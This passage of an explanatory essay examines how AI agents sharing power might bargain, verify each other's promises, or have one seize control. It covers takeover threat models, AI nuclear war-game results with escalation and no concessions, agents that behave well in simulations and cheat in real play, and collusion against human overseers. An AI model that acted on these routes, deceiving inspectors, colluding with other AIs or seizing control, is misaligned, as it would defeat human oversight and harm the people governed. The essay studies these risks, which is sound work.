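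Suppose an attack takes about 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the second agent is 15 days behind. If the lag and the attack time are uncertain by a few days, and the defence time by about one day, the first agent has a 0.3 per cent chance of taking over. If the lag were 27 days, its chance would be 50 per cent. If an attack took 6 days and the lag were 60, it would be almost certain to take over.

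Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think an attack will probably take less time than either the lag or the defence, which makes a single winner likely. They would prefer several agents to survive. If only one agent in ten shared human values, a single winner would have a 10 per cent chance of being safe for people, whereas a large group would probably include some that sided with humanity. They accept that a long war could change this judgement, since people might be caught in the fighting.

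The model may overstate how easy a takeover would be, because it assumes that the leader always wants to attack and that an attack always defeats a rival that has not finished its defence. It also leaves out retaliation and bargaining. But it may understate the risk to agents that survive the first contest, because each major new technology could start another. If each contest had a 5 per cent chance of producing a single winner, two co-rulers would have a 36 per cent chance of both surviving twenty contests.

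### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments with language models offer a little direct evidence about how AI systems behave when power is shifting. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

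| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly made some actions more extreme than the player had chosen. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the scenarios. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), a summary from Payne's own university, King's College London, gives the 95 per cent figure for nuclear threats instead.

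No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25 per cent of the time. In every game about a rising power and a declining one, the models argued for acting before an opportunity passed, much as the theory of preventive war predicts.

GPT-5.2 also escalated further when games had a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline, on a scale that ended at 1,000. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. This is consistent with the repeated game, in which a player that knows it is in the last round need not fear later punishment.

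Copies of the same model did not reliably keep the peace. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible but reached the nuclear level by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other's signals, and their game lasted 40 turns. This is weak evidence against the hope that AI agents with a common origin would cooperate easily, as there was only one such game for each model.

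Payne also describes earlier work. A 2024 study found language models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In a 2025 tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with nearly 32,000 decisions, OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative while Google's exploited cooperative opponents. A developer's models can therefore look peaceful in one game and dangerous in another. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* introduces research that follows up on the King's College simulations and argues that AI will matter more for how humans think about escalation than for launch decisions.

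All this is weak evidence about future co-rulers. There were only twenty-one games, and accidents occurred in 86 per cent of them. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios might explain part of the deadlines' effect. The models were also playing assigned characters, including a leader described in his instructions as unpredictable, and the games simulated a crisis between states rather than an attempt at joint rule.

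Nothing real was at stake for the models either. Common Dreams also quotes Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at Princeton, who suggests that AI models may not understand stakes as humans do. An autonomous agent whose own hardware was at risk might be more cautious than these models or more ruthless, and we can't tell which from a role-play. Payne himself said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving chatbots control of missiles and that they currently advise people. Still, the simulations give some reason not to assume that AI systems will make concessions by default.

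### Whether faster negotiation would solve the problem

Optimists can reply that AI would speed up diplomacy as well as technological change. If ten years' worth of new weapons arrived in one year, AI agents might hold ten years' worth of talks in the same period. They could try thousands of possible splits in a few minutes and revise them whenever the odds changed. This would probably help prevent wars that start because the parties misjudge each other or run out of time.

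Fast talks do much less to solve a commitment problem. In the two-year example, even if A and B could hold a million rounds of talks this year, B could get no more than 1 from this year's yield, and A could still cut B's share next year. If B's chance of winning were about to fall to 0.5, peace would be worth at most 1.4 to B, compared with 1.5 for war.

More frequent talks are less useful for preventing war than Powell's general condition can make them look. In his model, war follows when power shifts by more in one period than the parties save by not fighting. More frequent talks would make the shift between rounds small, but a declining side can look further ahead than the next round. If ten small losses will soon leave it as weak as one large loss would, it has much the same reason to attack before the first of them.

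More information can also show that no acceptable deal exists. Britain made several concessions to Germany in the 1930s while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. Powell argues that as the British government became surer of Hitler's aims, it grew more convinced that it would rather fight than satisfy him.

Speed would be more useful if the agents could trade the sources of power, as in Chadefaux's model. An agent that made a breakthrough could immediately transfer computing time to its partner until the balance was restored. But some resources would move much more slowly than negotiations. New chips take months to make and power stations take years to build, while a cyberattack might take seconds. An agent that had pulled ahead would also have less reason to share, so the agents would need to agree on a rule for transfers before either knew who would benefit.

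Slowing the shifts may be easier than speeding up the response. Co-rulers could require thirty days' notice before either began a very large training run, and give the other a right to object. In the model from *The Polarity Problem*, this would lengthen the time needed to prepare an attack but not the time needed for defence. The notice rule would work only if each agent could detect a run the other tried to hide.

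## Whether AI agents could make promises that can be checked

The value of a rule such as thirty days' notice depends on how well each co-ruler can check whether the other is keeping it. Unlike a human ruler, an AI agent runs on code that its partner might inspect. Game theorists have studied what rivals could achieve if they could read each other's code completely, and the results are encouraging, but real AI systems are far from meeting that condition.

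### Agents that read each other's code

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, describes a version in which each of two players either keeps 1 or gives the other player 3. If both give, each gets 3, and if both keep, each gets 1. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by keeping than by giving, so two selfish players both keep.

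In a program game, the players submit computer programs that choose for them, and each program can read the other before choosing. Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the simplest example, both players submit a program that gives if the other program is identical to it and keeps otherwise. Each player then gets 3, but a player who switched to a program that keeps would get only 1.

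This kind of promise needs no third party to guarantee it. It also works between players who will never meet again, because each player's program can check the other's code for a planned betrayal and respond in the same round. Fearon's gunslingers could keep the peace if they could read each other's intentions this reliably.

Programs can sustain almost any terms, including unfair ones. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes Tennenholtz's proof that a program equilibrium exists for every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others tried to minimise its payoff. For example, one player could give every time and the other only 60 per cent of the time, for payoffs of 1.8 and 3.4 respectively. The first player would accept because the second player's program would otherwise always keep. Two programs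 that always keep are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes good agreements possible but doesn't rule out bad ones.

The identical-program rule is also very fragile. One extra space in the code would make two otherwise identical programs refuse to cooperate, and agents from different developers would never match. A sturdier program searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two copies of this program will find the proof and cooperate if they can search for long enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

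Small differences in such rules can change the outcome. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect sounds friendlier, but two copies of it defect against each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that this program cooperates with the more suspicious one, which defects against it.

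### A program that simulates its partner

Proofs about large AI systems may be impossible, so a simpler approach is for one program to run the other and see what it does. If both programs did this, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that has a small probability, such as 0.05, of cooperating without running the simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does.

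When two copies meet, the first has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating immediately. If it doesn't, it simulates the second, which has the same 5 per cent chance and otherwise simulates the first again. Eventually one of these runs cooperates immediately and every earlier run copies that choice, so the two always cooperate, after an average of 1/0.05 = 20 runs.

A program that always defects gets cooperation only 5 per cent of the time. In the example above, it would get 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.15, while a program that cooperated would get 3. Oesterheld's program would lose very little to the defector, getting 0.95 instead of 1. A higher chance of cooperating without looking would save computing time but make defection more attractive. At 50 per cent, the average falls to two runs, but the defector gets 2.5.

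This program responds to what its partner does, however the partner's code is written. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that it also cooperates with programs that search for proofs. Agents built in different ways could therefore cooperate without first agreeing on a common design.

Simulation is harder to use with three or more co-rulers. If each program simulates two others with a probability of 0.95, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the simulations multiply instead of ending. It is also hard to tell which program is at fault, because one that defects in a simulation may be punishing a third for defecting first. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which sets a common number of steps to simulate. Without that shared sequence, simulation cannot sustain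 every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

The method also assumes that a program cannot tell a simulation from a real interaction. An AI agent that could tell the difference could cooperate in every simulation and then cheat in the real one.

### Tests with language models

Language models can write and read programs like these. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) had models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that make random choices, as Oesterheld's does. Newer models would probably do better, but getting one program in eight wrong would be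 a serious problem for co-rulers.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. The agents revised their programs over ten rounds, after seeing the opponent's previous code. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers then simulated a population in which the more successful types of agent spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either honest or deceptive agents could take over. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents told only to maximise their score won. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round, and later relied more on how the opponent had behaved.

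These agents read short programs that a model had written, whereas co-rulers would need to understand the model itself. An AI agent could use a short, readable program to make a particular decision, but it could still cheat in some other way.

Other tests have given agents more conventional ways to cooperate. *CoopEval* (2026) compared repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts. One well-designed proposal was often enough to make every agent cooperate, especially with contracts. Reputation was much less effective than repeated play, and models cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents that negotiated their own contracts performed poorly in asymmetric settings, which suggests that such contracts may also work poorly for co-rulers of unequal strength. Co-rulers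 would also need a way to make a contract binding.

More capable agents may not be more cooperative. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models that reasoned better defected more readily when they played only once. It also describes a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, where analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

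Duclaux and colleagues tested transparency more directly by varying how much programs could learn about each other. When programs could learn more, they could sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation emerged as successful programs spread. Even when the eight programs in the study could read each other completely, everyone cooperated in some equilibria, both players cooperated 61 per cent of the time in one, and nobody cooperated in others.

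Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a danger, because AI systems that can trust each other might collude against the people overseeing them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) also counts collusion as a type of failure, along with conflict and poor coordination. Checkable promises could similarly let AI co-rulers act as a single ruler over the people under them.

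### Disclosing secrets on conditions

Checkable promises might also help rivals that, like Japan in 1904, cannot prove their strength without giving away their plans. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) showed that agents with private information can reach efficient outcomes if they can commit to disclosing it only under certain conditions.

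In the earlier example, A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, so no split satisfies both. Suppose A's confidence comes from a secret weapon. A could commit to sharing proof of the weapon only if B's program would use the proof just to choose a split. If the proof convinced B, B would accept anything above 0.1, and any split that gave A between 0.7 and 0.9 would satisfy both.

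A human negotiator who learned about the weapon could not forget it. An AI agent might be able to send a copy of itself to examine the evidence, have the copy report only an acceptable split, and then delete it. A would still need to know that the copy had not passed on anything else, and B would need to know that the evidence was genuine. So conditional disclosure, like the other promises, depends on the ability to check programs.

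### What an agent's weights reveal

A modern AI system's weights are much harder to understand than an ordinary program. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that automated training sets hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Researchers can sometimes link some of these weights to particular inputs or outputs, but nobody can say with certainty why a system made a choice or how it would act in circumstances unlike its training.

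Greater intelligence might not be enough to let AI agents check each other's promises. Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of a worm with 302 nerve cells. Scientists have mapped the connections between these cells but still cannot explain most of what the worm does. One reader replied that the comparison may be unfair, because the map does not show how strong each connection is. An agent with a full copy of its partner's weights could run the copy and test it in situations where it had a chance to cheat.

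Such tests would be useful evidence, but the partner might recognise them or behave differently in a situation nobody had thought to test. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act, and inspectors can read that too. Developers' reports from 2026 generally treat this reasoning as useful for catching misbehaviour, but not as a complete or guaranteed account of why a model acts as it does.

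Leskelä suggests that AI systems might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to understand, because agents that others could trust would gain more from trade. If so, promises between AI agents would be least reliable early on, when power might also be shifting fastest. Even a perfectly readable agent could break an agreement through something it set up before the inspection, such as a hidden program elsewhere.

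A far more capable system could inspect the agents instead. Unlike a jointly built enforcer, this arbitrator would only judge whether promises were sincere, so it might need no weapons. But it would have to stay much more capable than the agents it inspected, and Leskelä doubts that the benefits of cooperation would always justify the resources required. Agents could also rely on chains of trust. If A and C cannot understand each other but both trust B, perhaps because B shares A's design and has a long history with C, B could vouch for each to the other.

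Inspection meant to prevent a first strike could also make one easier, because an agent that handed over its weights would be helping its partner look for weaknesses to exploit in a surprise attack. Oesterheld notes on AXRP that trading firms do not show competitors how their trading programs work, because one firm's gain is usually another's loss.

### Whether the inspected system is the one in use

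An inspector might approve one system while the agent uses another. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists changes made after inspection as one problem for agreements based on reading code. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that a file of weights has not changed, but not that the agent is running that file or has no others.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this problem for states, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it had a decisive advantage. One way would be to guarantee that its AI systems could not help with such an attack, or would refuse to. Rivals would have to verify this for every powerful system they knew about, and verify that there were no others.

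The first check is hard partly because anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. The United States would have to show that nobody had altered the model since the inspection, and it might want to keep other details of the model secret. The second check could require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country to rule out hidden data centres.

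Computing hardware is easier to inspect than intentions. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. Inspectors would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, then track new ones and monitor how their owners used them.

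This plan is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but two AI agents could use similar methods to check that neither was secretly training a successor. They would have to keep lowering the limits on computing, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing. They would also have to monitor how each used chips after training, since an agent can become more capable by thinking for longer.

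### Binding successors

A promise is of little use if the agent that made it can build a successor that is free to break it. Patell and Guest suggest that each AI system could refuse to help build its successor unless that successor carried the same guarantee, including the duty to pass it on. They expect this to be extremely difficult, because developers cannot yet reliably control how a single system behaves, let alone a long series of successors.

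Small chances of failure would add up as AI systems were replaced. If a promise had a 99 per cent chance of surviving each replacement, it would have about a 61 per cent chance of surviving fifty. With a new system every six months, fifty replacements would take only 25 years, while Andorra's co-rulers have had more than seven centuries of successions.

A guarantee that no later AI system could drop would also carry risks. It would have to resist changes to the system's goals, which people may need to make if they discover that those goals are dangerous. Patell and Guest warn that the same technology could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

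Since inspection may never settle the matter, a co-ruler could also try to reassure its partner by making sacrifices. Most sacrifices would not distinguish an honest agent from a patient cheat, because a cheat that expected to gain 100 by seizing everything later would happily give up 10 today to look trustworthy. Fear of losing its reputation might not deter a cheat either, because once it had a decisive advantage, it would no longer need others' goodwill. An agent could also be honest today and change its aims when the opportunity arrived, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem.

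They think it more promising to put something valuable in escrow, which its owner would lose by breaking the promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Two AI agents could similarly host some of each other's chips. However, a deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to an agent about to control everything, and a strong enough agent might take its chips back by force.

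Imperfect reassurance can prevent a war. Suppose fighting now is worth 0.3 to B, while peace is worth 0.5 if A keeps its word and nothing if A doesn't. B will keep the peace if it thinks A is at least 60 per cent likely to keep its word. Raising B's confidence from 50 to 65 per cent would be enough, even though B would still have serious doubts. Patell and Guest similarly argue that restraint is much easier to demonstrate when rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible.

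### Racing to commit first

An agent that can make believable promises can also make believable demands. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. In a commitment race, each side similarly hurries to bind itself before the other does.

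Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. If neither makes a binding demand, they split it equally. If one commits to accepting no less than 0.8, the other does best to take 0.2. If both commit to 0.8, they fight, and each ends up with only 0.1. When A thinks B will commit with probability b, committing is better for A if

0.8(1 − b) + 0.1b > 0.5(1 − b) + 0.2b,

which is true whenever b is below 0.75. If the two agents are alike and must choose at the same moment, the equilibrium is for each to commit 75 per cent of the time. They then fight 56 per cent of the time, and each can expect only 0.275, barely half of what it would get if neither could commit.

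Readable code could make races to commit first more dangerous, because agents could not dismiss hasty demands as bluffs. An agent might commit before it had learned much about its partner, since learning takes time and the partner might commit first. Agents sharing control could reduce the danger by agreeing early on that neither will honour demands made before a certain date, or by using conditional commitments that take the other side's commitments into account. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* also mentions work by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) on restrictions guaranteed not to leave any party worse off.

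Leskelä suggests that threats may be harder to make believable than offers, because verifying an agent's intentions may take a lot of work from both sides and the target of a threat has no reason to help. A kidnapper could hardly get a lawyer to draw up a contract binding him to kill his hostages. But a simple automatic device, such as a missile system that fires when its sensors detect an attack, can be understood with little cooperation and is better suited to threats than to complicated agreements. If AI agents could build such devices before they could read each other's weights, they might be able to make believable threats before they could make believable complicated agreements.

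### Why the speed of cheating matters

Even unreliable inspections can work if they are repeated. If each inspection has an independent 30 per cent chance of catching a cheat, the chance that at least one of n inspections does so is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

| Inspections before the cheating succeeds | Chance of catching it in time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 94% |

With an inspection every three months, a secret project that took a year would face four of them. If faster AI research cut the project to three months, it would face one, and the same inspectors would catch 30 per cent of cheats instead of 76. In the earlier example of a bid for dominance, the threat of sabotage worked only if it stopped at least 71 per cent of bids. If detection always led to successful sabotage, four inspections could meet that standard, but one could not.

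More frequent inspections might help detect cheating, and AI inspectors might carry them out with little effort. But a weekly check might detect less than a quarterly one, and each check could also raise a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm were 2 per cent per check, at least one would occur in 8 per cent of years with quarterly inspections and in 65 per cent with weekly inspections. If agents might respond to a false alarm with a first strike, the added false alarms could be worse than missing some cheating.

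Arms-control inspectors have had the advantage of looking for large objects that take a long time to build. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design, so each side could check the other's promises without learning all its secrets. AI agents would need a similar way to check a model's weights without copying them.

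Inspectors have done much worse when they did not know where to look. International inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s, but the scale of its secret weapons programme came out only after the Gulf War of 1991. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme while a party to it. Chips in a large data centre, like missiles, are easier to find than a secret laboratory, but a copied set of model weights is easier to hide than either.

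Slow detection of treaty violations also did not have to end in disaster. Inspections under the 1987 missile treaty stopped in 2001, and in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a missile it had begun testing several years earlier. The United States had time to collect evidence, complain and eventually withdraw, because a few extra missiles could not give Russia control of everything. If an AI agent made several years of undetected progress, its partner might have no useful response.

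## Agreements that can be revised and agreements that last forever

Even if AI agents could check every promise they made to each other, they would still have to decide how long the promises should bind them. Several of the most durable human agreements lasted partly because the parties kept revising them.

### How lasting settlements changed

Andorra has kept the same two offices for more than seven centuries, but the terms of the arrangement have changed. The agreement of 1278 gave the bishop and the count tribute in alternate years and a joint role in the courts. A second agreement ten years later stopped either of them from building a castle without the other's consent. Andorrans gained a council of their own in 1419, and a reform of 1866 let heads of household vote for it. The tribute changed much less. In the early 1990s Andorra was still paying the French president 960 francs one year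 and the bishop 460 pesetas the next, along with hams, cheeses and chickens.

In 1993 Andorran voters approved a constitution that made the people sovereign. The bishop and the president stayed on as joint heads of state with mostly ceremonial duties. Strictly speaking, they were no longer co-rulers, because final authority had passed to the people. Andorra is therefore a better example of an arrangement that adapted than of two rulers keeping joint power under fixed terms.

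Under their Compromise of 1867, Austria and Hungary shared a monarch, an army and a foreign policy indefinitely, but they had to renew their customs union and their contributions to common spending every ten years. The historian Richard Roberts notes that their monetary union ran for almost fifty years without serious disruption. Renewal was still difficult. Hungary repeatedly threatened to leave, and so won more than its proportional share of control over the common central bank. In 1897 the Austrian parliament could not agree on new terms, and the government had to extend the old ones by decree. The Compromise lasted until the empire's defeat in 1918, but its shared monarch was an advantage that rival states would lack.

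The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed any of its full members to call a review conference once it had been in force for thirty years. Forethought suggests that this clause may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would turn out to be. Nobody called the conference when the date came in 1991, and the members instead adopted a protocol that banned mining. Any full member can call for a review of the protocol from 2048, but the ban will continue unless binding rules on mining replace it. The old terms stay in place if the members miss a deadline, unlike in Austria-Hungary, where a missed deadline put the customs union at risk.

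Intelsat, an international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites, began with terms its members expected to replace. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States started in 1964 with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed support from other members holding 12.5 per cent of the votes. In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 limited the American share to 40 per cent.

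The United States gave up its majority largely because it wanted a worldwide system that other countries would join willingly. It also had little to fear from being outvoted on satellites. An AI agent that gave up its majority over the data centres it ran on could be risking its survival.

### Why some constitutions last

National constitutions provide a much larger sample. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half last more than nineteen years. The publisher's description of the book gives nine years instead of nineteen, and *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, a paper from the same project, puts the mean at 17. By any of these measures, most constitutions end within their writers' lifetimes.

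Wars and other crises make constitutions more likely to fail, and Elkins and colleagues treat ambitious leaders as one of the main threats. In their theory, a constitution is a bargain that the parties replace when amending it would be harder than starting again. Three design features help it survive. If it is flexible, the parties can adjust it without abandoning it. If many groups helped write it, more of them have a reason to defend it. If it is specific, people can more easily tell when somebody has broken it.

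The American constitution, the oldest still in force, fits this theory badly. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports Ginsburg and Melton's view that a small group wrote it in defiance of the group's mandate, left out much of the detail and made it very hard to change. Norway's constitution, the second oldest, fits better. The Local adds that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have reached their hundredth year, although many were too young to have had the chance. Norway's foreign ministry funded the programme that published the comparison, which is a reason to be careful with its praise of Norway's constitution.

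Norway's parliament has amended the constitution hundreds of times, but it can vote on a proposal only after the next general election. Legislators who propose a change therefore can't be sure which party will be in power when the vote is held. AI co-rulers could copy this by requiring a long delay between proposing new terms and adopting them, so that neither could be sure which of them would benefit.

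The statistics don't prove that flexibility makes constitutions last, because calm and prosperous countries may also find it easier to write flexible ones. The theory's point about including many groups is still relevant to AI, because two agents could write detailed, flexible terms for themselves while giving the people they govern no part in the agreement, as Britain and France did in the New Hebrides.

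### How AI could make terms permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years. One reason is that co-rulers could store an AI system that had learned their aims in detail, and their successors could consult it about situations nobody had foreseen. A written text cannot settle every new case. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would have thought of a modern technology.

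Copying the system would protect it from errors. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If the system uses the majority value of three copies, the chance of an error falls to about 3 in a million, and with five copies it is about 1 in 100 million. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is reasonable for small hardware faults but not for an earthquake that destroys a data centre. If the copies were spread over several continents, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

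The institution would also need AI systems to carry out its goals. No one can yet control an AI system's goals exactly, but *AGI and Lock-in* argues that lock-in would only require goals close to what the system's makers wanted. The systems would need no more than human-level ability. They could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster competitors.

These systems would have to learn about a changing world without changing their goals. Before an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, give each the same facts and arguments in a different order, and compare their answers. Copies that had learned little could supervise those that had learned more. A majority vote would filter out random changes, but not a change that affected every copy the same way. A very cautious institution could refuse to consider arguments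 that had altered its systems' goals, or stop philosophical and technological progress altogether.

Finally, an agreement could last forever only if no rival were able to interrupt it. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power. It would have to stop anyone else from building weapons that could destroy it or from founding a rival society in space. It could probably afford the necessary surveillance, since renting as much computing power as a human brain may use already cost only about $10 an hour in 2022.

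Two co-rulers would not meet this condition while each could still fight the other. They might meet it by building an AI enforcer together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that such an agreement could continue indefinitely even if both parties came to regret it.

The claim goes far beyond the historical record. If half of all constitutions fail within nineteen years, about 3.6 per cent fail each year. An institution with a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years would need a yearly failure rate of about 1 in 10 million. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are fairly confident that such an institution could store its goals and defend itself. They are less sure that its AI systems could have the right goals and keep them, and they can't rule out every source of change. They also worry that power would be so centralised that a cyberattack could do worldwide damage.

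They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth, which could last for millions of years by refusing to change. Over billions of years, it would have to leave a dying Earth and might meet aliens. They say little about how likely any of this is. Perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution that they could not later correct. And if careful reasoning eventually led everyone to similar values, only institutions that banned such reasoning could keep very different values.

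Lock-in could also happen gradually. An institution might at first invest only enough to last a few decades, then use that time to make itself last for centuries. Co-rulers that planned to reconsider their agreement later would have to make sure the enforcer did not become impossible to change in the meantime.

### What a review reopens

Revision lets co-rulers correct a mistake, but it also lets the stronger one demand a larger share. Suppose A and B agreed to an even split when each had an even chance of winning a war. By the review date, the odds have moved to 80/20 in A's favour, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the total by fighting. A can now expect 70 per cent from a war and B 10 per cent, so both will accept a new agreement only if it gives A between 70 and 90 per cent.

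| A's chance of winning at the review | Share A can get without a war | Can an even split survive? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40–60% | Yes |
| 60% | 50–70% | Only just |
| 80% | 70–90% | No |

If the old terms continue by default, A must break the agreement to get more. Suppose an enforcer would penalize A by k for breaking it. A then gains by fighting only if 0.7 − k is more than 0.5, so a penalty of at least 0.2 would preserve the even split. If the agreement expires instead, A breaks no promise by demanding more, and the penalty never applies. Without an enforcer, the default rule matters little, because A can threaten war in either case.

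Both sides have reason to build up their strength before the review. Suppose that the new split will match each side's odds of winning, and that either side can raise its odds by 10 percentage points by spending 0.2 on weapons or more capable AI. If the shared resources yield 1 a year and the new terms last twenty years, the extra tenth is worth 2, ignoring any discount for delay. But if both sides spend the 0.2, the odds stay the same and both have wasted their money. Forethought warns that such a race for a stronger bargaining position could make the original deal collapse before it expires.

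Shorter terms would reduce the reward for winning each race. If the next agreement lasted only one year and any lead faded before the following review, the extra tenth would be worth 0.1, less than the 0.2 given up to gain it. But a lead that lasted would bring gains at every later review, and short terms would keep the parties bargaining constantly. A permanent agreement would end these races, but being ahead at signing would bring a far greater reward, because the extra tenth would last forever.

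### The case for settling early

Forethought's argument for settling before anyone knows who would win applies even when one side is ahead. In its example, two powers with logarithmic utility compete for 10,000 units. If one has an 80 per cent chance of winning, about 8,400 units are left to bargain over after each side receives the minimum it would accept.

Suppose that news next year is equally likely to move the leader's chance to 65 or 95 per cent. At 65 per cent, about 9,600 units would be left, and at 95 per cent about 3,700. The average is only about 6,600, so the parties should expect to lose by waiting. Rational parties can't expect the odds to move in a particular direction, because they would already have changed their estimates to match.

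The leader may still want to delay, because waiting improves its bargaining position. Forethought replies that the weaker side can offer it a larger share to sign now, and that both would benefit. This assumes that they can agree on the odds and enforce the deal. They must also agree on the share before the situation changes, which may be difficult during rapid AI progress.

Outsiders also have reasons to favour an early deal. The terms would probably be more equal, so no single ruler's values would control the whole future. People could compare two societies, and the societies could trade, for example by each giving way on the moral questions that mattered most to the other.

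Settling early also means making enormous decisions before anyone understands them well. A party that loses a fair bet may regret it without having made a mistake. It is more worrying if a party later finds that it reasoned poorly, perhaps because it didn't understand what its resources could do or relied on AI advice it couldn't judge. A country could recover from a bad trade deal over a generation, but it might never recover from signing away most of the galaxy.

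### Staged terms, caps and voiding rules

Forethought suggests that a first agreement could cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. This would limit the damage from a bad agreement, but it would give up much of the benefit of settling before a winner emerged, because a side that had pulled far ahead after 20 years could claim most of what remained.

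Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat approach to a joint AI project led by the United States. Its draft treaty is an interim arrangement, with definitive terms due within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members.

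Five years after AGI could be much too late, since one country might have gained a decisive advantage by then. The proposal therefore gives the leaders of every founding member a way to shut down the project's data centres. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These measures would help keep the United States from taking over the project before the members agreed on final terms. Two AI agents could use similar controls, but these might tempt either agent to strike first.

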